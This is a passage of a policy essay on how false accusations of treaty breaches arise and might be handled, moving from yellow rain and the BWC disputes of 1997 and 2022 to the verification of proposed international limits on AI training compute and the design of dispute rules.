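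In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, looked at one of the yellow samples under a microscope and saw mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples, and every one was mostly pollen. American officials then proposed that the enemy had added the pollen deliberately to carry the toxin into people's lungs, and one of them called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

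Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist, thought the spots were bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes, while flying too high to be seen easily. Some Chinese villagers had also mistaken bee droppings for poison sprayed by aircraft in 1976.

The toxin results did not hold up either. A US Army laboratory tested 251 samples from the sites of alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes, and British, French and Swedish government laboratories also found none. The Minnesota laboratory that reported the toxins had worked with large amounts of them for years, so traces left on its equipment may have contaminated the samples. According to a 1987 US military report, the laboratory had also found toxins in 24 of 146 people tested only for comparison.

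The refugees' accounts were the last of the evidence to lose credibility. From 1983 a team from the US State and Defense Departments re-interviewed witnesses and compared what they said. A man who had claimed to see an attack "with his own eyes" now said others had told him about it. Earlier interviewers had spoken only to people who said they had witnessed attacks, and had asked them leading questions.

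In November 1985 the team told Washington that its information on attacks against the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support a conclusion. The US government never publicly acknowledged this or withdrew the charge. Meselson took part in the dispute, so he was not a neutral historian of it, but the laboratory results came from the United States itself, its allies and neutral Sweden, none of which had an obvious reason to help the Soviet Union.

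An accuser who makes a charge in good faith can later refuse to withdraw it. In 1981 American officials could reasonably have believed their witnesses and their laboratory. Once the Secretary of State had made the charge in public, admitting the error would have been politically damaging, and they found reasons to dismiss each new result.

A standing body of investigators would probably have found the error sooner. The UN sent experts at the time, but they could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. Yet the most useful work required only a microscope, a second laboratory and careful interviews in Thai refugee camps, all of which were possible without entering either country. Meselson and Robinson recommend making these checks routine, and they are best done before a government has committed itself to an accusation.

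### What investigators can and cannot do

Cuba's charge resembles the yellow rain charge more than it resembles Russia's. People saw a hostile government's aircraft release something, found a strange blight soon afterwards and connected the two. If the Secretary-General had sent entomologists to Matanzas early in 1997, they might have traced the pest to a cargo or a seedbed before Cuba told the whole UN it was under attack. Cuba could then have accepted a natural explanation fairly easily, but this would have been much harder by the time the parties met in August.

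An inspection would almost certainly not have settled Russia's charge. Investigators could have counted the strains in Odessa, looked for large fermenters and read the project files. They would probably have reported that the site was a public health laboratory with poor records, but Russia could have accepted every fact and still claimed that its purpose was hostile.

An inspection would have mattered more to governments that had not taken sides. In 2022 they could judge the charge only from papers by the two sides and their allies. Some were probably avoiding trouble and would have stayed silent whatever an inspector found. Others would have had a reason to reject the charge without having to trust the United States.

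Investigators can also preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost. The team in Syria collected samples within days of the Ghouta attack. If outside specialists had catalogued Ukraine's microbe collections before the invasion, Ukraine could have destroyed the cultures for safety and still shown what they were.

No inspector can prove that a country has no weapons programme anywhere. UNIDIR notes that about 25 states are believed to have had one in the past century, and that many of these programmes became known only after they had ended. The experts in Mozambique said they could not confirm the allegation, but they did not declare it false. An innocent state can expect similar wording, and a determined accuser will point out that it does not clear the state.

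### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising because the United States had ended the protocol talks in 2001, although American diplomats had said in 2022 that the parties should explore possible verification measures. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) argued that the parties should stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the political opening.

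There were few details to analyse. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan. The United States submitted no paper on the subject to the BWC's meetings that December. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

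Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested at the event that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not connect verification with AI when he returned to the subject at the end of his speech. When an audience member asked how anyone would check that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

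The American plan for AI verification seems to have gone no further. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in February 2026 the United States wanted the planned working group on verification to consider only Articles I and II, which cover the ban itself and the destruction of existing stocks. Guthrie's daily accounts for CBW Events of the August session do not mention the plan.

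SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, argues that AI could strengthen the oversight of laboratories, export controls and the parties' reporting. Software might detect, for example, that a laboratory has bought far more growth medium than its declared work requires, and a government could then ask about the purchase.

The AI system that Trump promised everyone could trust would not have helped much with either of the formal charges. In 1997 the missing evidence was physical, since nobody examined the aeroplane or the insects. In 2022 the parties had more documents than they could use and disagreed about what the documents meant. A government that rejects the findings of inspectors it helped to appoint could reject a computer's findings more easily, especially if a rival had built the system.

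## What evidence could answer a false charge of secret AI training

As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on AI training. The limits that one government might accuse another of breaking are only proposals, and so are most of the methods for checking compliance.

The United States and China have agreed to little more than talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they would hold a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Chinese President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders did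 agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but this would not restrict anyone's AI training.

### What an accuser could allege

Most proposed agreements would limit the size of a training run, the computation that produces an AI model. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a stated size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), another at 10²⁵ and the other two at 10²⁷, so the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest.

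Under such an agreement, a government could accuse a rival of building a data centre without declaring it. Like Cuba's 1997 charge, the accusation concerns something physical, so a visitor could check it if the accuser names the place. If the accuser says only that the data centre is somewhere in a large country, the accused is in much the same position as Ukraine in 2022.

A charge that a known data centre had carried out a training run above the limit would also resemble Cuba's. It would concern an event with dates and a stated size, and the limit would apply whatever the developer wanted the model for.

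A charge about a forbidden purpose would be more like Russia's. An agreement might ban training AI for cyberattacks, for example. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so the accused government could admit to every computation and dispute only its purpose, as governments do under Article I of the BWC.

Bans on certain kinds of research would have the same difficulty. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing between research that makes models more capable and everything else. In its example, a company that slows down cuts this research from 66 per cent of its computing to 20 per cent. The proposal needed a separate supplement to explain where capabilities research ends and other research begins, and a hostile government could dispute that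 line indefinitely.

AI negotiators can therefore limit something that inspectors can count, which the BWC's drafters could not do. This is very useful, but only as long as size remains a fair guide to danger.

### An honest accuser with the wrong number

Outsiders can overestimate the size of a training run without meaning to mislead. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that public estimates of the computing used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world.

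AI companies usually keep these figures from their competitors, so outsiders estimate them from clues such as prices and the speed of chips. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had guessed that one generation of Claude Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the work of about 50,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov cut the guess to about 25,000 H100s in a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

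If a treaty had set the limit at 10²⁶, Nesov's first estimate would have implied that Anthropic had used three times the limit, when it had probably complied. A government with the same public information could have sincerely accused it of a breach. Anthropic corrected the estimate by publishing its own figure, but a state under suspicion could not expect a rival to accept a figure that came from the state itself.

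Part of the discrepancy may come from how people count operations. Nesov's first guess assumed that the chips used 8-bit numbers, and the revised one assumes 16-bit numbers. Chips of the H100's generation can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations in the same time. If an agreement did not define how to count operations, two governments could agree about which chips ran and for how long but still disagree about whether the run was legal.

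The statement also raises a problem for limits based on size. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on checking computing power, since a secret project might need less than negotiators had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require, and estimated that even with the latest improvements a developer would need about 10²⁶ operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Both points are fair, but the computing power needed is falling. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ to regulators since June.

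Each time negotiators lower a limit to keep up, it covers smaller data centres, which are harder to find. They could instead regulate what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours combining tests of finished models with measures of how far AI takes part in developing new AI, and giving independent evaluators access to the laboratories. This approach would track the danger more closely than counting operations. But governments could more easily disagree about what a test score means than about how many chips are in a building, so regulating capabilities might improve safety while making accusations harder to settle.

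### Clearing the computers that everyone knows about

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, confirming that declared computers did only what their owners reported and confirming that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones.

An innocent state has a fairly good chance of showing that it did not use its declared computers for secret training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how it could do so. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Verifiers choose some of the declared jobs and re-run parts of them in a computing centre that both sides trust. If they repeat a stretch of a training run and get the same partly trained model that the data centre saved at the time, the entry is probably true. They then add up the chip-hours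 that they cannot explain. If there are too few for a forbidden run, the state can answer the charge without relying on claims about its motives.

How well an accounting of chip use can answer the charge depends on its margin of error and on how many chips the country has. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their accounting scheme is too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Suppose verifiers had the same margin for a country with 10,000 H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over a year, the unexplained 6 per cent could hide a training run of roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a limit of 10²⁵. In a country with a million H100s, it could hide a run 100 times larger. A cheat would still have to combine the hidden computing time into one working project, but this method would have the most trouble clearing the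 American and Chinese governments, which are the most likely to face such a charge.

Security features in a chip could help answer a false charge by logging traces of the chip's activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this offers the clearest view of how owners use their chips, but it requires trusting whoever designed and built them. A government that controlled the supplier might be able to falsify the log, so its rivals could reasonably doubt a record that cleared it. Power meters and devices that intercept the data passing between chips would provide a separate check, and engineers could add some versions to existing hardware. All these methods still have unsolved technical problems.

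A chip could also help to prove its location by replying to signals from servers around the world. A quick reply would show that the chip was close to the server that sent the signal, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could put another device in the declared building to send the replies while the real chip worked elsewhere.

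Inspections need the least new technology. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This is much easier than measuring stocks of bacteria, because chips can't multiply. An inspection could therefore show that a named site holds no undeclared chips. It would be less useful against a charge about past training, because inspectors can't see what the chips were doing before the visit unless somebody kept records.

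Inspectors could also check that chips cannot take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest joining chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because that only requires sending out small amounts of text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to train with thousands of other chips. The accused would not have to reveal its code, because the accuser could examine how the chips are connected, which is easier to agree on than what they are being used for.

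Many of these methods are years away from use. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they describe are not ready, and they call a computing centre that rival governments both trust "a tall order". If governments signed an agreement in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on on-site inspections.

### The chips that nobody has declared

However good its records are, a state can show inspectors only the chips it has. If a rival claims it has others elsewhere, visits to declared sites cannot answer the charge.

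An inventory of the world's AI chips is the most promising way to narrow down whether a country could be training AI in secret. A few companies control the supply. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and follow them to a monitored building. If those records matched what a country declared, they would limit how many chips it could be hiding, and the country would be cleared if that number were too small for the training it was accused of.

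Chips that manufacturers have already sold are hard to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. With more work, researchers could trace some of the remaining 4.5 million to smaller companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total.

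A gap in the inventory does not prove guilt either. Chips break, and owners scrap them, resell them or lose them to smugglers. A government with poor records might not be able to explain a few thousand missing chips, and an accuser could use that gap as Russia used the Odessa institute's duplicate tubes.

Satellites can search without anybody's permission, but they are only good at finding large facilities. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building. One program for spotting data centres in images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

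Electricity records have similar limits, and an investigator needs the local power company's help to get them. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the computers that mine cryptocurrency. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency sites. An analyst could honestly mistake one for a secret AI project, and a visit would correct the error. Satellite images and power records can lead inspectors to a guilty state's data centre, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a small one.

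Even small sites could carry out large training runs. Assuming again 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, one of 10²⁵ in a month and one of 10²⁶ in under ten months. A data centre near the smallest size that satellites reliably find could therefore easily exceed the stricter proposed limits, and in less than a year could match the computing used to train most of the Claude models of 2026. A government could also split a run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, although coordinating them would be harder.

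These figures assume that nobody is hiding facilities. If a government is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

An accuser can always propose another hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers clusters of chips on the seabed, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how to detect them or knew whether anyone could build them at the necessary scale. Such research could help an innocent state by showing that a hiding place is impractical. Until then, a propagandist can make the allegation freely.

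### Insiders

A large secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might reveal it. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check bans on research, treats covert projects as a separate problem from monitoring organisations that have declared themselves. Insiders would be most valuable for exposing covert projects. An engineer who names a building can turn a vague charge into one that inspectors can test.

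A lack of whistleblowers can't clear a government of the charge. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers' value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government might keep the group small or threaten its members' families. Silence would mean more in a country where staff can safely contact foreign inspectors, but even there it could lower suspicion only a little. Interviews have the same limit, because verifiers do not know how well a person can lie.

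Intelligence agencies may have the best information about hidden chips, but they are reluctant to share it. If an accuser cites an intercepted message that it will not publish, other governments must decide whether to trust the accuser, as many did in 1997 and 2022.

### How much a charge should count

The accuser's habits matter as much as the inspection. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates of any real government's behaviour.

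Suppose that, before anybody accuses a state, there is a 10 per cent chance that it has broken the limit. In 1,000 such cases, 100 states are guilty and 900 are innocent. A careful accuser makes a charge in 80 per cent of the guilty cases and 5 per cent of the innocent ones, which produces 80 true charges and 45 false ones. A charge from this accuser therefore has an 80 in 125, or 64 per cent, chance of being true.

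A frequent accuser makes a charge in 90 per cent of the guilty cases and 60 per cent of the innocent ones. That produces 90 true charges and 540 false ones, so a charge has only about a 14 per cent chance of being true. This accuser misses fewer violations than the careful one, but its charges raise the probability of guilt only slightly above the original 10 per cent.

Now suppose that inspectors investigate every charge, catch 70 per cent of violations, and wrongly report a violation in 2 per cent of innocent cases.

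| Chance that the accused is guilty | Careful accuser | Frequent accuser |
|---|---|---|
| After the charge | 64% | 14% |
| After inspectors find nothing | 35% | 5% |
| After inspectors report a violation | 98% | 85% |

The inspection largely refutes the frequent accuser's charge. An innocent state is worse off when the accuser is a careful government that has made an honest mistake, perhaps by overestimating a training run as Nesov did. Even after a clean inspection, other governments would have reason to put the chance of guilt at about one in three. A single inspection would lower that to 5 per cent only if it could catch about 97 per cent of violations.

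Other governments would struggle to estimate how often an accuser makes false charges. They can count its charges, but they can't tell how many were false without knowing the outcomes. The BWC's two formal cases, brought by Cuba and Russia, both ended without a finding, so neither helps other governments judge how far to trust the next charge from either country. Reliable investigations would help here too, because each would add to the accuser's record as well as settling, or partly settling, the case at hand.

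More checks would help an innocent state if they could fail for different reasons. In the careful accuser's case, a second clean result of the same quality would lower the chance of guilt from 35 per cent to 14 per cent, and a third would lower it to 5 per cent. Baker and colleagues want several largely independent methods partly for this reason. But chip logs, repeated training runs and visits to declared buildings would all miss a cluster in an undeclared warehouse. If the accuser says the chips are elsewhere, governments would learn little more from three inspections of the same data centre than from one.

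## Rules that could blunt propaganda charges under an AI agreement

Better evidence helps an innocent state only if an agreement has rules for collecting it and showing it to other governments. Researchers who propose AI agreements have written far more about catching cheats than about handling accusations, and the dispute procedures they suggest mostly assume that the accuser is sincere.

### What researchers have proposed

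Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. They treat resolving disputes and penalising violations as a separate part of an agreement and leave it out of their analysis. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists enforcement and the design of institutions as future work.

Two long reports from 2025 address the subject more directly. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that verification should expose states that break their promises and let states that keep them show this openly, officially and continuously. Ukraine had no such way to show its compliance in 2022. The report also makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI, and treaties may have to cover even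 those uses. It does not assume that a government might make accusations it doesn't believe.

According to Baker and colleagues, a checking state with inconclusive evidence can ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts, then investigate the doubtful site more intensively, then seek more access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it can demand that the other state switch off some or all of its AI computers during the inquiry. These steps suit sincere doubts, but a hostile government could create doubt on purpose, and a shutdown would do its rival great harm before anyone had found a violation. Baker and colleagues do address false allegations by employees, which cash rewards for whistleblowers could encourage. They suggest paying only when someone independently confirms the story.

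The fullest set of rules is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement with the help of a permanent technical body. A dispute would go through these steps:

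- The accuser notifies the accused, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused acknowledges the concern within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
- If this does not settle the matter, the accuser may ask for a challenge inspection. That takes "credible information" and the agreement of every Council member.
- The accused must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
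- The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.
- If the Council finds a breach, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

The draft's definitions would prevent several arguments. Verifiers would count operations as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the chips used, whichever total is higher, so governments could not dispute the method. Parties would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would not have to prove what a hidden data centre was for, or even what it had computed, because the undeclared chips would themselves be a breach. The BWC cannot work this way because almost every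 country may lawfully keep dangerous microbes.

The rules for disputes are weaker. China and the United States could each block an inspection of itself, just as an accused state can block a finding under the BWC. The articles on inspections and disputes set no penalty for a false charge and no limit on the number of questions or on how often an accuser can repeat a charge.

### What an accuser must bring

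Some of the rules below come from existing treaties or these proposals. The others are inferences from what went wrong in 1997 and 2022.

Governments disagreed in 2022 about how much evidence Article VI of the BWC requires, and a "credible information" rule would probably lead to the same argument. A clearer minimum standard would require the accuser to name a place, a period and the obligation allegedly broken, and to supply at least one piece of evidence that would be surprising if the accused were innocent. Most of Russia's documents would have failed this test, because a country with ordinary public health laboratories would have produced much the same papers. But Cuba's evidence might have failed too, and its charge was worth checking. The standard should therefore be higher when the accuser wants stronger action. A government might need only a plausible reason to ask a question, more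 evidence to get an inspection, and strong evidence to obtain sanctions.

Any such standard favours countries with spy satellites and agents abroad. Scher and colleagues expect the parties' own intelligence to be a key source of information, and few governments have much of it. A small state with a well-founded suspicion could have no evidence to submit. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that independent researchers build a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, which they could do without any government's consent. Small states could cite this database, although anyone running a secret project would try to keep evidence of it out of these sources.

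A rule requiring new evidence for a repeated charge would have stopped Russia from bringing the same questions back to Geneva in 2023. The rule should protect an accused state only if it opened the site and answered the questions the first time. Otherwise, a guilty state could obstruct the first inquiry and then use the rule to block a second. Someone would still have to judge whether a document was new in substance, since a determined accuser can always find another one.

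Russia also kept adding questions during the 2022 meeting. Requiring the accuser to file a final list of questions with the charge would prevent this and make short deadlines fair. Without a limit, Scher and colleagues' draft would let an accuser send a rival 2,000 pages and complain five days later that the rival had not explained itself. One round of follow-up questions, limited to what the accused had said, would still let an honest investigator pursue an answer.

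### Who investigates and who decides

A permanent technical body could publish its findings without the consent of the accuser and the accused. Both BWC meetings needed that consent. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its staff compare what a state declares with what inspectors find and with other information, including what governments volunteer about each other. Krawec writes that they reach a conclusion on each state's programme roughly once a year. They can therefore check a new accusation against information they already have. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the agency can also start a special inspection when it considers its information insufficient.

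An AI body could build up a similar file. Scher and colleagues propose that parties register their large groups of chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Their technical body would also clarify which research the agreement restricts, so that governments could settle a definition before anyone was accused under it. But any Council member could veto the body's decisions, and the draft leaves unclear whether a report of facts counts as a decision.

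*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that even an independent agency like the IAEA loses some legitimacy when its findings enter great-power politics, and cites Iran as a case in which the consequences of a breach took decades to arrive. The paper also notes that inspectors can measure physical things without matching the skill of the people they inspect, but need comparable skill to judge what an AI model can do. A technical body's findings would therefore be hardest to contradict if it kept to checking chips, power and records.

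Member governments would still have to decide how to respond to a breach and whether to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused could not vote, neither could block the decision alone. The permanent members of the Security Council have mostly ignored their duty to abstain when they are party to a dispute, so an AI agreement should not count the votes of either party. This rule would not work if the agreement's Council consisted only of the United States and China, because nobody would be left to vote when one accused the other. Scher and colleagues allow the Council to grow, but they give both countries a veto because no agreement is viable without them, and either might refuse to join if others could send inspectors to its military sites.

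An accused state's allies would still vote, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would make it harder for them to block an inspection. Under that rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters object. If 19 members of a 21-member council could vote on a case, the allies would need 15 votes to stop an inspection, compared with ten under a rule that required a majority in favour.

The convention's rule would also let weak charges through, which makes a limit like the draft's 20 inspections a year attractive. But a guilty state's allies could use up the limit by requesting inspections of harmless sites, so the technical body would need the power to set such requests aside.

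Every inspection also gives inspectors a chance to spy. Those looking for hidden chips might learn how a company designs its data centres or where an army keeps its computers. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the technical body must give everything it receives to China and the United States, which would give any third country good reason to worry.

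Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that new tools could allow verification without exposing secrets. In one design from the 2025 report, software in a neutral data centre checks a state's records, releases only the results and then deletes the sensitive data. This suits declared computers whose owner cooperates. If a state is accused of keeping undeclared chips in a building, somebody has to look inside. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits as highly effective but invasive, and video inspections as less effective but intrusive mainly during setup. A state might accept cameras where it would refuse visitors, although its accuser could then object to where the cameras pointed.

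### Publicity and penalties

By the time governments could publish their papers in September 2022, Russia had been giving briefings on its charge for six months. If a technical body had published the charge and the answers together, a reader who looked up the mosquito drone would have found the American reply about patents beside it. No treaty can stop a minister from calling a press conference first, and more people would probably see the press conference than the official page. An agreement could refuse to process a charge that the accuser had already made public, but this would punish an honest government whose charge leaked.

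If governments exchanged evidence confidentially for a few days before publication, an accuser could drop a mistaken charge without the embarrassment that American officials faced over yellow rain. Some evidence would have to stay secret longer to protect its source, so the public would depend on the technical body's summary of it.

Penalties for abusive charges are easy to get wrong. In the earlier illustration, inspectors would fail to confirm about 68 of the careful accuser's 125 charges, and 24 of those 68 would be true. Punishing every unconfirmed charge would therefore punish a careful government for more than half of its charges. Small states would be the first to stop making charges, because a fine that China or the United States would barely notice could hurt a small state.

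It would be safer to penalise an accuser's conduct, such as forging a document or refusing to show cited evidence to the technical body. Making the accuser pay for the inspection would not deter a rich country, but losing the right to request inspections for a year might. Member governments would probably split by political alliance over whether a charge was abusive, so the technical body should first establish what the accuser did. A milder approach, suggested by Baker and colleagues' rule for whistleblowers, is to withhold the reward. For a propagandist the reward is attention, so a treaty conference could decline to debate a charge that inspectors had examined and not confirmed.

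### One charge under two sets of rules

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations and requires parties to declare every large group of chips. Thirty-five days before a treaty conference, one government accuses a rival of having just started a forbidden run on 10,000 undeclared H100s in a building on a named industrial estate. At the speed assumed in the earlier estimates, those chips would finish the run in 29 days. The accused country is not a great power, but it has an ally among the permanent members of the Security Council.

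With rules like the BWC's, and with the later steps at the pace of 2022, the case could go like this:

- **Day 0:** The accuser announces its charge on television and asks a depositary for a consultative meeting. The accused denies everything.
- **Day 29:** If the charge is true, the model is finished.
- **Day 30:** Governments meet informally to discuss arrangements.
- **Day 35:** The conference opens, and no outsider has visited the building. The accuser wants the final declaration to mention the charge, the accused objects, and either can block the text.
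- **Day 60:** The formal consultative meeting opens.
- **Day 74:** The meeting closes with a report that records no consensus.
- **Day 119:** The accuser complains to the Security Council.
- **Day 128:** The Council votes on an investigation, and the ally vetoes it.

If the accused is innocent, it remains under suspicion throughout the conference. It can invite foreign experts to the building, as Georgia did with the Lugar laboratory, but the accuser can decline to come. If the accused is guilty, it has finished the model before the first formal session and has had months to move the chips.

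The revised rules combine deadlines from Scher and colleagues' draft with the chemical treaty's presumption in favour of inspection and the other changes suggested above. The times allowed for checking the evidence and writing the report are guesses.

- **Day 0:** The accuser files its charge with the technical body in confidence, giving the address, its evidence and a closed list of questions.
- **Day 3:** The body finds that satellite images of new cooling equipment meet the standard for an inspection, and that nobody has declared a data centre at that address. It notifies the accused and the council, whose other members have 12 hours to stop the inspection. Too few object.
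- **Day 5:** The 24 hours for opening the site run out and the inspectors go in. Officials have been watching the exits since the day before.
- **Day 8:** The accused answers the questions, and the body publishes the charge and the answers together.
- **Day 20:** The body publishes the inspectors' findings without needing either government's approval.
- **Day 35:** The conference opens with those findings in front of it.

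If the building turns out to be a cryptocurrency mine, the accused can show the conference an independent report. The accuser may still say that the chips were moved out before the inspectors came, or that they are in another building, and some people will believe it. But the accuser would need new evidence to reopen the case officially.

If the charge is true, inspectors find the chips on day 5, when the run is about one-sixth complete. They do not have to prove what the chips were computing. But the plan depends on three days of secrecy, and a member of the technical body's staff could warn the accused. Removing 10,000 chips in that time would be difficult and conspicuous, but copying the partly trained model and taking it away would be much easier. If the run had finished before the accuser noticed it, inspectors could confiscate the hardware and still not know where the model was.

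The accuser can also choose when to file. If it files five days before the conference instead of 35, delegates arrive on the day the inspectors enter the building, so they have a charge to discuss but no findings. The conference could postpone debate on any charge filed in the previous three weeks. That would hinder propaganda, but it would also delay debate on a genuine and urgent discovery.

### A great power that refuses entry

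Suppose the accused is China or the United States, and its guards turn the inspectors away on day 5. Under the BWC-style rules, no inspectors would have been sent, because the accused could have vetoed the investigation.

The revised rules at least establish when and where a state refused a visit. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as a breach, and that other states could presume the refusal hides a more serious one. This presumption is risky because even an innocent great power has military sites that it would close to anyone, and a propagandist who knew this would name one of them. The accused state should be able to offer an alternative, such as cameras or measurements of heat and power use from outside the fence. Refusing every alternative would be much stronger evidence of guilt than refusing a visit.

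The two sides could arrange some of this before any dispute. Harack and colleagues sketch a system, which they call highly speculative, in which both sides inspect a shipping container full of chips and seal it. The owner then takes it to a secret location, and sensors report whether anyone has tampered with it. An army could show that its declared chips were being used within the rules without revealing where they were, but it could not show that it had no undeclared chips.

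Other governments would have few ways to make a great power admit inspectors. Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only countries that comply with international safeguards should be able to import the most advanced chips. This would put heavy pressure on most countries, but little on the United States, whose companies design many of those chips. The pressure on China would fall as it makes more of its own.

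*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless governments can switch off each other's chips. This gives an innocent great power a reason to let inspectors in, since a propaganda charge also threatens its reputation. A guilty one might accept some bad publicity in order to finish its model. It could also leave the agreement, with 12 months' notice under Scher and colleagues' draft or four months' notice under Finke's recommendation.

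Scher and colleagues would permit force as a last resort. Any party could sabotage or seize a state's chips or bomb its data centres on "credible evidence" that the state was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits has that aim, so an accusation of one hidden training run could be enough to justify an attack. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and could not use the danger as a pretext for conquest or regime change, and the Council would review its actions. But the attacker would judge the evidence itself before acting, and if it were China or the United States, it could presumably block a finding against it.

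Russia used its charge about Ukrainian laboratories to justify an invasion, although the BWC gave it no right to use force in response. A treaty that granted that right would make a false accusation far more useful to an aggressor. Governments could reduce this danger by forbidding any attack until the technical body had reported. In the worked case that would mean waiting until day 20, and a great power that believed its rival was days from completing a superintelligence might not wait.
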